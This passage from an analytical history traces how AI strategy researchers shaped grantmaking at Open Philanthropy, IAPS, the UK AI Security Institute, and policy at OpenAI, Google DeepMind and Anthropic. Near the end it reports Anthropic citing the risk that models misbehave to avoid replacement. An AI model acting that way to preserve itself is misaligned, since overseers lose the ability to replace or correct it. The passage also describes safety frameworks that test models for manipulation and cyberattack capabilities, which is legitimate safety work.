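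The timing also limits how much influence the team can have had. The funder had made AI a priority and backed OpenAI and CSET before the team published anything, and the team's first results roughly agreed with what Karnofsky already believed. Research that confirms a policy can be valuable, particularly when a different answer would have moved hundreds of millions of dollars, but an outsider could not detect its effect in the budget.

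Later spending shifted towards catastrophic risks. Through 2022, about 30% of the funder's money had gone to its longtermist areas, which included pandemics as well as AI. In 2025 its catastrophic risks division expected to give more than $500 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, and the whole organisation gave just over $1 billion, so the share was roughly half. Berger wrote that a shortage of good projects had mostly limited longtermist spending before 2022, and that these areas had since matured. Technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025 because more capable models had made experiments more useful and the team issued a detailed call for proposals and approved grants faster. Berger's explanations have little to do with the reports, and the reports' influence on these totals can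 only be inferred.

There is better evidence that strategy research influenced the direction of some grants. Cotra moved from research to leading the funder's technical AI safety grants, a job that included analysing how AI might cause a catastrophe and which research might prevent it. In 2024 the technical safety team spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, and Berger reported that governments and AI companies were already using some of them. Cotra had spent years trying to forecast AI progress and had obvious reasons to want such tests, but plenty of people who had never read the timelines report wanted them too.

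Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy and came to run its AI governance grants, gave the clearest account of how strategic knowledge affected funding. In 2020 and 2021 he described a programme that spent heavily on research and on training people, because he could name few policies that would clearly make transformative AI safer. In April 2023 he wrote that much had changed and listed twelve policies for the United States that he tentatively favoured, including licences for the most powerful models and tracking of advanced chips. He acknowledged that the state of strategic knowledge had determined what he could sensibly fund, but he was drawing on the whole field and didn't credit the change to his colleagues' reports.

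### One funder's views and a whole field

A funder this large can spread its opinions without trying to. Applicants learn what it believes and describe their projects accordingly, and young researchers choose topics that lead to jobs. *Doing EA Better*, a 2023 post by anonymous effective altruists, argued that reliance on a few very rich donors made people afraid to criticise those donors' assumptions. If the funder's forecast is wrong, many organisations may make the same mistake. Cotra's median forecast of 2050 is the obvious worry, because a field that treated it as settled would have put too much into slow projects, such as training future experts.

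The funder did publish its reasoning, along with the hostile reviews of Carlsmith's report, and in 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI timelines and risk. Berger wrote in 2026 that the funder had no single theory of how to make AI go well and funded a range of approaches. He also warned his staff against behaving as though they had all the answers or treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

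Publication helps only if people who depend on the funder are willing to disagree with it, and the evidence on that is mixed. The experienced people Muehlhauser interviewed in 2021 disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would be safer, so the funder had plainly not imposed one strategy on everyone. But while a critic could publish a rival forecast for free, they could rarely find another donor to fund the programme it implied. That has begun to change. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money the funder raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million in 2025.

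### What became of the team

The worldview investigations team ended in the second half of 2025 because its members left. Davidson went to Forethought early in the year, Finnveden moved to Redwood Research in the summer, and Carlsmith left in the autumn to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. Some of the team's last work came out elsewhere, including Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's study of how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Cotra also left the staff that year.

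In mid-2025 the funder deliberately closed a second group, which compared priorities among catastrophic risks. David Bernard, who led it in its last year, wrote that it "never really achieved product-market fit". The grantmakers already had broad remits, and they knew their fields and the people in them better than his researchers did. His team ended up helping with various projects and improving how the funder assessed grants. Senior staff decided that this work would not answer their most important strategic questions and that the researchers could do more elsewhere. The same kind of team worked better in global health, where an analyst can read an unfamiliar literature and build a cost model. Bernard wrote that with both groups gone, the catastrophic risks side had little pure research capacity left, although grantmaking there still involved a good deal of research. Ozzie, the forum user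 whose question Bernard was answering, thought the subject was under-investigated and could not see who else would take on the larger projects.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name that reflected its growing work for other donors. It announced that its programmes would become funds that any philanthropist could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger said he was very sad to lose Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith, but took it as a good sign that other organisations could now employ people to do strategy research. He increasingly lacked researchers who could turn that research into grants. He wrote that a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety research was still far from a funding plan.

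The closest thing to a successor is the Short Timelines Special Projects team, led by Claire Zabel, who had run the funder's programme for bringing people into the field. Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel* describes the team's job as finding and carrying out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. Max Daniel, who had criticised free-standing strategy research, is a senior program officer there and now does the kind he recommended. The team added a chief of staff and a program associate in May 2026.

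One of its job advertisements, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* on DailyRemote, sought people to identify "super scalable spending opportunities", meaning projects that could usefully spend billions or even tens of billions of dollars within the next couple of years. The 2019 team had asked whether transformative AI was likely enough to deserve a large share of the budget. Zabel's researchers work on the assumption that it will arrive early, much as Karnofsky did in his nearcasts, and look for projects to fund.

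## Strategy work for governments and in think tanks, 2018 to 2026

Open Philanthropy also paid for strategists at other organisations, including Rethink Priorities, which Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford had led since 2018, when it was a two-person research team. On an early staff list, Rethink Priorities assigned AI governance and strategy to Michael Aird, who also covered nuclear war, and Linch Zhang, who also covered forecasting. Open Philanthropy supported the organisation in July 2021 and later gave it $2,728,319 over two years to expand its research on AI governance.

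The department that housed this work grew from three people to 19 during 2022, counting fellows and temporary contractors, some of whom worked on subjects other than AI. Rethink Priorities (2022) planned to choose its AI projects based on what Open Philanthropy and other "key stakeholders" wanted, as well as its own judgement. About a third of its research across all subjects that year was commissioned, mainly by Open Philanthropy. Its managers saw a risk that most of this effort would achieve very little if a funder did not change its thinking in response to the research.

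Much of the AI team's early work was broad. Staff ran the survey on intermediate goals, scored forecasts that AI researchers had made in 2016, studied how large language models spread from one developer to the next, and organised a retreat on long-term AI strategy.

### From strategic clarity to policy windows

By June 2023 the AI Governance and Strategy team had 11 staff and had narrowed its work to computing power, China, the conduct of AI companies, and regulation in the United States. Aird and colleagues (2023), in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team*, wrote that the team should do somewhat more work that bore directly on decisions and somewhat less on "improving strategic clarity", at least for the coming months. Their reasons were that many chances to influence policy had opened since October 2022, and that strategic research went out of date sooner because events were moving so fast.

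The first reason is stronger, because a briefing on a bill is of little use after the vote, while a study of whether slower AI progress would be safer can usually wait a month. The second applies at least as much to policy research, since an analysis of export controls has to be redone whenever the government changes the rules.

Aird had favoured broad research in 2020 and did not renounce that view. He and his colleagues called most of the changes small or moderate, and thought the team might return to strategic questions once it had more expertise or governments were less receptive. But only months earlier he had called the lack of strategic clarity a key bottleneck, and his team was now leaving more of that problem to others. Carrick Flynn had wanted policy work to wait for strategy research, but in 2023 Aird's team put policy work first because officials were asking for more advice than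 it had the staff to give.

Three people whose work focused on AI companies now planned to publish recommendations every two to four weeks. Bill Anderson-Samways continued one broad project, a study of how likely governments were to take part in building advanced AI, but he now belonged to the group working on US regulation.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Later in 2023 the team became a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) (Rethink Priorities, 2023). It opened with teams on AI regulation, on computing power, and on China and international governance, according to IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. None of the three was dedicated to strategy, although the founders promised recommendations grounded in "strategic considerations".

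The work cost $1.5 million in 2023, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, which reproduces the charity's tax filing. That year's output included a report on the smuggling of AI chips into China and a study with GovAI of the risks and benefits of releasing highly capable models openly. Rethink Priorities remained the legal sponsor, and its board oversaw the new institute. According to IAPS's *Governance*, the institute refuses money from for-profit companies, so it depends on foundations and individual donors. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a further grant of $2,916,898.

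In 2025 Jenny Marron, who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, became executive director of IAPS, and Wildeford, a co-founder, became chief strategy officer. According to IAPS's announcement, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*, he is responsible for the institute's long-term vision and strategic research priorities. IAPS took on ten staff that year and chose 29 policy fellows from more than 5,600 applicants.

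Some of the broad work has since come back. In early 2026 the International Strategy team had four full-time staff and was looking for a new manager and one or two researchers. IAPS's job advert, *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, divides the team's work into two styles. "China-watching" means reading Chinese sources, often in Mandarin, and explaining them to English-speaking policymakers. "Strategic thinking" means research on what should happen internationally as AI advances, and on issues officials are likely to face in a year or more. One of its example papers, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, uses Bostrom's term in its title and deals with how states might deter one another from building superintelligence.

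Other staff work more directly on current policy. A compute team studies chips and export controls. According to IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, the Frontier Security team covers AI systems that carry out cyber operations on their own, the use of AI in defence, and preparation for serious incidents. Its managers value knowledge of macrostrategy in a recruit as one of seven kinds of useful expertise, which also include military procurement and command and control.

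At most a few people at IAPS therefore work on strategy in the broad sense. 80,000 Hours leaves the institute off its 2026 list of places to do macrostrategy, though the list includes Rethink Priorities itself, which has since started a separate AI strategy team. Aird left for a centre at the RAND Corporation that grew to more than 100 people, and he now runs AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, according to its page *Michael Aird*.

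The move towards policy did give IAPS more specific results to report. IAPS (2025) reported that two bills in the US Congress had incorporated its research. The Chip Security Act drew on its work on location verification (technical ways to check where an exported chip is), and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act drew on its proposal to reward people who report smuggling. IAPS also said that the passages on location verification and research priorities in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations.

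These claims are more precise than anything FHI or GovAI said about their own influence, and a sponsor's aide could easily confirm or deny them. Until somebody does, they show only that IAPS held briefings and meetings in Washington and that its proposals resemble the texts. The resemblance is stronger evidence of influence for an unusual idea, such as a whistleblower programme at a particular bureau, than for location verification, which several think tanks were promoting. It is weaker still for the Action Plan, because the White House had received more than 10,000 public comments.

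### Strategy staff at the UK AI Security Institute

Unlike think-tank researchers, who have to persuade officials to read their work, the strategists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are officials themselves. The British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the institute at that year's Bletchley summit. AISI tests advanced AI systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It had about 200 staff when it advertised for a director (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*).

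The AI Security Institute had nine staff in its strategy team when it advertised for a team lead, on a salary of £54,415 to £64,995. The advert, *Strategy Lead*, lists three jobs for the team: setting the institute's overall direction, making sure its leaders take effective decisions, and securing the political support it needs. The team also calls itself a source of "friendly scrutiny" on whether the institute is having any impact.

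The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this kind of work in its job listing *Strategy Associate*. An associate breaks an ambiguous question into parts and works out what evidence would change the answer. The associate then studies the technology, the regulations and what similar organisations do, writes a paper for the executive committee, and follows the recommendation through to a decision. Associates also brief ministers and help align the research teams' plans with the institute's direction. AISI requires experience in a strategy consultancy or a central strategy team, while knowledge of advanced AI is desirable but not essential.

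The difference makes sense because, for the problems these staff handle, knowing how to move a proposal through several ministries matters more than having a view on how fast AI will take off. Recent examples for the team lead included reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against unauthorised access to computers, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. Someone who tests whether a model can hack a system or produce illegal images may commit an offence, so the institute needed changes in the law before it could expand its research.

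Other people at AISI do work closer to strategy research. According to AI Security Institute's *Strategic Awareness*, the Strategic Awareness team builds scenarios and tracks possible paths to AGI so that officials can prepare for them. Individual research teams also have their own planners. AI Security Institute's *Head of Strategy and Delivery* describes one such post, for the group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

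Evidence that any of these people shaped a particular priority is harder to find. The strongest case is Brigit Goebelbecker, AISI's Strategy Principal, who worked with the executive team for two years while the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026), which announced that the Cooperative AI Foundation had hired her as chief executive, credits her with "a central role in developing AISI's priorities". The announcement doesn't name any of those priorities, and a new employer has reason to praise its hire. The AI Security Institute reported major steps in 2025 to clarify its strategy, while she worked there, but the timing doesn't show what she contributed.

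Nate Burnikell set research strategy and led the technical teams as deputy director of the Research Unit, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment as chief strategy officer in August. He had already shaped the research as the researchers' manager before he held a strategy title. AISI's director and chief research officer share final responsibility for its strategy, so the strategy team's role is to advise them. The team has very close contact with them, but outsiders can't tell which decisions it changed.

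### Toby Ord and the United Nations

Toby Ord's contact with the UN was more limited, but he contributed to *Our Common Agenda*, a set of proposals for reforming international cooperation that Secretary-General António Guterres published in September 2021. Four of the recommendations at the end of Ord's *The Precipice* have counterparts in the report.

| Subject | Ord in *The Precipice* | Guterres in *Our Common Agenda* |
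|---|---|---|
| AI | International collaboration on safety, and research on alignment and on how to govern advanced AI | Regulation to keep AI in line with shared global values, as part of a Global Digital Compact |
| Institutions | Explore new international institutions for reducing existential risk | An emergency platform for global crises, and a new role for the UN's dormant Trusteeship Council |
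| Future generations | Look for ways to represent them in national and international bodies | A special envoy and a declaration |
| Foresight | Better scanning for new and unforeseen risks | A Futures Laboratory, and a report on global risks every five years |

Ord's recommendations and the UN report's are most alike on institutions and foresight, and least alike on AI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, higher than for any other risk he considered, and wanted research on keeping such systems under control. Guterres proposed regulating AI alongside measures on internet access, data protection and misleading content online. Ord also made many specific recommendations on nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, that have no close equivalent among the UN report's main proposals.

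Several of the shared ideas were also older than Ord's book. Kofi Annan suggested in 1997 that the Trusteeship Council could look after the global environment, and a 2013 report by Ban Ki-moon discussed a UN high commissioner for future generations. An official drafting *Our Common Agenda* could have found both ideas in the UN's own files.

The comparison gives no reason to grade Ord's influence higher than inferred. 80,000 Hours writes only that FHI's ideas "seem to have been taken seriously". The most likely effect is on how the report framed the problem. The UN had long discussed future generations in connection with the environment and development, while Ord specialised in the risk of human extinction. A statement from one of the drafters would settle how much of that framing came from him.

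### Paul Ehrlich and population control

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) played a smaller part in the history of population policy than 80,000 Hours suggests by comparing it with Ord's work.

The American case is the mildest. Nixon's population commission was set up to study the question. Its chairman, John D. Rockefeller III, had founded the Population Council in 1952 and had spent years asking presidents to act. A committee that President Johnson appointed in 1968 had already recommended such a commission. In 1972 Rockefeller's commission recommended wider access to contraception and abortion, and Nixon publicly rejected both recommendations.

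India's coercion was far worse. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in one year, 1976 to 1977, during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), traces the campaign to a movement of foundations, aid agencies, UN bodies and Indian officials that had been growing since the 1950s. Johnson had pressed India on family planning in the mid-1960s, when it depended on American grain. Sripati Chandrasekhar, India's minister for family planning, had proposed compulsory sterilisation for men with three or more children before Ehrlich's book appeared. Ehrlich did not give India the idea, but he did endorse it, which is bad enough. He wrote that the United States should have pushed India to adopt the plan.

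The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found a different foreign source for China's policy. In *Just One Child* (2008), she describes how Song Jian, a missile scientist, met European researchers in 1978 who were applying control theory to population, in work that drew on *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 study of resources and collapse. Song returned to China, made computer projections of its population, and used them to argue for a limit of one child per couple. China had been campaigning for later marriage and smaller families since the early 1970s, so he was pushing its leaders further in a direction they had already chosen.

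The journalist Charles Mann gave Ehrlich a larger part, arguing in *Smithsonian* magazine in 2018 that the book fuelled a crusade that led to human rights abuses around the world. It sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich often appeared on American television. A book that popular may well have made it easier for governments and donors to pay for population control, or harder for critics to object. Such influence is plausible but nearly impossible to measure, much like the effect of *Superintelligence* on donations to FHI.

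Song's part in the one-child policy is better documented than Ehrlich's and is the more relevant warning for AI strategists. He took a speculative model from abroad and presented its output as precise science to leaders who could impose the result on a billion people. A government can't undo eight million sterilisations when the forecast behind them fails. Guterres's proposals, by contrast, would have done little harm if Ord's estimates were wrong, because an unneeded laboratory can be closed or an envoy's post abolished.

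## Strategy teams inside AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Strategists at AI companies work closer than anyone else in the field to the people who decide what to train and when to release it, but a recommendation to wait can cost their employers money. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours lists the "preparedness" teams at some AI companies as places to do macrostrategy, but warns that these jobs don't always allow people to do it full-time. OpenAI has set up more strategy teams than any other AI company, and has closed most of them.

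### Policy research at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, whom the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had hired as a policy fellow in 2016, joined OpenAI in 2018. He began as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and ended as senior advisor for AGI readiness.

One of the policy team's early problems was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI feared people would use to produce disinformation. The company released it in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, so that outsiders had time to look for misuse before the next release. Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues explained the approach in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

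Brundage says in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He says they also drove the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and the company's safeguards. His staff ran this work themselves, so their part in it is clearer than the influence most outside advisers claim. It is harder to tell how often a red team's findings delayed or changed a release.

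OpenAI's formal safety rules came from a separate group, the Preparedness team led by the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry. Under the team's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI scored models on four dangers, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. It could release a model only if the model scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Brundage does not list the framework among his teams' achievements.

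In a careers guide published in April 2024, Brundage (2024) wrote that companies value such researchers mainly for helping them make better decisions, so the researchers have less freedom than academics to choose their subjects. They also find it harder to publish, because readers may take a paper for the company's official position. In return, they can learn about a decision before it is made. Brundage thought many AI policy papers were of little use because they were too abstract to act on, or were specific but appeared after the decision.

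He was torn between making the most of the current moment in AI policy and thinking about how the available options could or should change. The second is closer to strategy and easier to postpone when a new model is about to come out.

Other strategists worked at OpenAI in the same years. Jade Leung, who had been at GovAI, led governance work at OpenAI before joining the British government's AI institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, was a governance researcher there from 2022 until April 2024. He said he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI.

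### The end of AGI Readiness

By 2024 Brundage was leading OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. He had come to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the team was particularly concerned a few companies might control far too much of the world's AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

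In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving and that the team would close. He gave several reasons for going:

- He had no time for research he thought important, and OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him, though he considered some limits reasonable and had helped to write them.
- He wanted to be less biased and to look less biased, since people rightly question policy ideas from a company with money at stake.
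- He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

He also wrote that neither OpenAI, any other leading company, nor the world was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. That decision doesn't explain why nobody took over his team.

*End of an Era*, published by Obsolete, treated Brundage's departure as another sign that the OpenAI people had known no longer existed. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August, and its sources said employees had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. These reports show that OpenAI was in a hurry, but they don't identify any advice from Brundage's team that executives resented.

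OpenAI also offered to fund Brundage's next organisation and give it early access to models, and OpenAI would have had no right to review its publications. A company trying to silence him would have been unlikely to make that offer. He had not decided whether to accept, because even money without conditions might compromise his independence.

The team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The rest of the staff were to join other teams, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to a new mission alignment team.

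Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and she testified that she could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She had given colleagues much the same reason in a message when she left in 2024, so she did not invent it for the trial. In that message she thanked the company for supporting unusual research, including work on whether AI systems might be sentient.

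Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board, wanted to spend part of his time outside the company on "AI grand strategy", the phrase Allan Dafoe had used in 2017. One of his questions was how to weigh the safety benefits of concentrating AI development, which puts more safety staff on each project, against the danger of concentrating power. Another was what companies and countries should do if a treaty is possible, and if it isn't. He thought he could study these questions better there than at OpenAI, though he conceded that research aimed directly at grand strategy might lack substance and that people might do better to build up the picture piece by piece. Max Daniel had raised a similar doubt about Convergence five years earlier.

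### Mission alignment and the chief futurist

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, about a month before AGI Readiness closed. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team was created to promote the company's stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, had been at the company since 2017 and had worked mainly on technical safety.

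OpenAI and Achiam described the team's work differently. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team a support function. Data Phoenix says it explained the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and helped check that the company's operations matched the mission. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded talk, Achiam says he spent much of his time on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it, and which new kinds of risk fell outside existing safety frameworks. The last of these is strategy research, so if Achiam's description is right, the team OpenAI closed did strategy research as well as communications.

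OpenAI closed its mission alignment team in early 2026, after about 16 months, and moved the team's seven employees to other teams. The company called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff were still doing similar work (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*).

Achiam became chief futurist, a role he described as experimental. He would study how AI might change society, the economy, science and security, and talk to experts in those fields. He would also be open with the public about what could go wrong as well as right. He had one colleague in the new office and hoped they would publish an essay about every two weeks. He still wanted to take part in the company's debates about its products and argue for the public interest.

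The Chinese business outlet Yicai described the move as a demotion. Its article *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) reported that Achiam had lost the power to review new products before launch. Achiam's talk mentions no such power, before or after the change, so the claim needs better evidence.

In July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He said he had no specific reason and had thought about leaving for a long time. He thought he could pursue the same mission outside a leading lab now that the whole world knew how much AI could do. 吕 saw his exit as part of a shift from safety towards commercial goals before OpenAI's stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him with other recent departures, including the heads of safety systems and ethics. Those departures suggest wider trouble in OpenAI's safety work,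 but they are little evidence about its strategy work in particular.

### Strategic Futures

By then OpenAI had already hired its next strategist, Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and often criticised both the industry and the government. He joined on 6 July to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would work on the company's policy for advanced AI and its internal governance. Ball writes in *That Untravell'd World* that the team is small and reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Its subjects include catastrophic risk, the effect of AI on jobs, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

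In August the team started a blog, opening with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), an essay on the concentration of power. Ball argued that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of many people: soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, officials to run the state, and workers whose wages and output they can tax. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the taxable wealth, a government may no longer need the consent of its people, who could lose their power even if they continue to vote.

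Ball wanted a balance in which no person, company or state could dominate the rest. He did not favour spreading AI as widely as possible, because then any malicious person might be able to harm millions. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he acknowledged that his principles are in tension. For example, he wanted people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, but also wanted a way to trace a dangerous action by an AI system to a responsible person or organisation.

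He soon questioned his employer's industry in public. In September he wrote that human experts could not, or soon would not be able to, guarantee that the most advanced systems would behave safely. He argued that racing towards machines nobody could control made no sense, and he called for international coordination. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reported that in the same week Altman told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with competitors.

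The only evidence that Ball influenced Altman is the timing. The Hugging Face breach had already led OpenAI to pause training that summer, and Altman knew about it without a strategist's help.

Ball was still in the job in November, when OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a lecture he had given at Harvard. In it, he predicted that urgent problems would keep arising as AI systems gained more abilities that were both useful and dangerous. He therefore expected people to set much of AI policy in a rush, and he wanted some of them to think about where it was all heading.

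### Allan Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind

Allan Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind in 2021 to lead its Long-term Strategy and Governance team. His later title, director of frontier safety and governance, no longer included "strategy", a word that had also been dropped at Oxford.

In 2023 the team's Toby Shevlane was lead author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Dafoe was the last of its 21 authors, and several others, including Ben Garfinkel, Sebastian Farquhar, Leung and Kokotajlo, had worked on AI strategy for years. The paper argued that developers should test whether a model could do serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks or by manipulating people, and whether it was inclined to. It also argued that they should use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model, and how well to protect it from theft.

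Google DeepMind adopted a version of this plan in May 2024 as its Frontier Safety Framework. Dafoe signed the announcement with Anca Dragan and Helen King. The framework's acknowledgements show that Dafoe's group helped write it. They list him among the leaders who directed the work and name five people who developed the framework, starting with Lewis Ho, a governance researcher who had written with Dafoe about international AI institutions.

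The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. Staff test for early signs that a model is approaching one. In the first version, they aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a trained model. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other measures such as more precise tests.

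That wording gives managers considerable discretion, and a revision in February 2025 gave them more. Google DeepMind wrote that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI made a similar change in April, saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The role of Dafoe's team in the rules is well documented, but examples of releases that Google DeepMind delayed because of them are much harder to find.

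### Anthropic and its promise to pause

At Anthropic, people who had been strategists elsewhere mostly worked on particular policies or, like Joe Carlsmith, on its AI model, Claude. Chief executive Dario Amodei has written much of the company's public strategy, including the essay announcing its November 2026 training delay. In March 2026 Anthropic combined its research on dangerous capabilities, social effects and economics into the Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had once led policy at OpenAI.

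Holden Karnofsky is the strategist whose role in a major decision is best documented. He formerly led Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed his resulting financial interest in the company.

Before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky had worked on the ideas behind its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into "AI safety levels", based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. More dangerous models required stricter protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could not meet the requirements in time, it would pause training or delay the model's release.

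Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, an outside group that later became METR, for originating the framework that inspired the policy. Karnofsky helped ARC Evals with the idea in 2023, while on leave from Open Philanthropy, and later wrote a paper for the Carnegie Endowment on such "if-then commitments". It is not clear from Anthropic's acknowledgement which parts of the idea were his.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals. It would still delay development if its leaders thought it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

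Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that he had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP. People had nonetheless come to think of it as a binding promise, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

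Karnofsky's influence here is the best-supported case of a strategist at these companies affecting a decision with an obvious commercial cost or benefit. The strict definition requires acknowledgement from the decision-maker, and this account comes from Karnofsky himself. But he wrote it publicly, as an Anthropic employee, about a document he had helped to draft, and he had little reason to exaggerate because he was accepting responsibility for something he expected many readers to dislike.

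He was making a strategic argument that if one company stops and the others don't, the careful company loses its lead and the world may be no safer. But a promise that the company can drop when keeping it would hurt the business gives competitors less reason to make the same promise. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. If so, that would also be a reason to slow down. Nine months later Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model, so it was still willing to pause, but outsiders could no longer point to a rule for when it had to.

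### Did Shulman and Bostrom lead Anthropic to AI welfare?

As an example of macrostrategy's influence, 80,000 Hours credits researchers such as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and notes that AI welfare is on Anthropic's agenda. This shows only that the researchers' work came before Anthropic's interest. "Pioneering" is also too strong, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam was discussing whether robots could be conscious, and whether they might have civil rights, in 1964.

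In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom added an argument about scale. People could copy digital minds cheaply and run them very fast, and might design them to have far more intense experiences than humans. Such minds might gain more from a given amount of resources than any person could. People could then do enormous wrong by ignoring the minds' interests, or lose nearly everything by giving those interests equal weight. The argument concerned a future civilisation and did not cover how a company should treat a chatbot.

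Their next paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), was more practical. They recommended storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and suggested that large AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. Anthropic later did something close to both. In September 2024 it hired Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare, and in November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

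There are other possible explanations for the strong resemblance. When Anthropic promised to keep the weights, it also cited the risk that models would misbehave to avoid replacement, some users' attachment to older models, and those models' value for research. A company might keep a model's weights for any of these reasons. Fish's job is a closer match, but by 2024 other researchers were also urging companies to make someone responsible for AI welfare.

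Anthropic has said more about where its interest came from. When it announced its model welfare programme in April 2025, it cited *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Fish and the philosopher David Chalmers. Anthropic said it had supported an early project on which the report was based. Long and another author, Patrick Butlin, had earlier worked at FHI, where Bostrom was director.

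Shulman and Bostrom plausibly influenced Anthropic indirectly. They helped make digital minds a research subject at FHI, researchers from FHI later wrote the report, and Anthropic cited it. Anthropic has acknowledged the report's importance, but Shulman and Bostrom's influence is inferred. Philosophers of mind had their own reasons to study machine consciousness, and they would probably have turned to language models once the models could produce fluent text about themselves. A statement from Fish or an Anthropic executive about what first persuaded the company to create the post could raise the grade.

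### Why the teams at OpenAI did not last

OpenAI's teams may have been short-lived because strategists lose their positions when their advice conflicts with commercial plans. Or the company may move their work to the staff who make the decisions, where it may have more effect. The closures don't show which explanation is right, because a company would close a separate team in either case.

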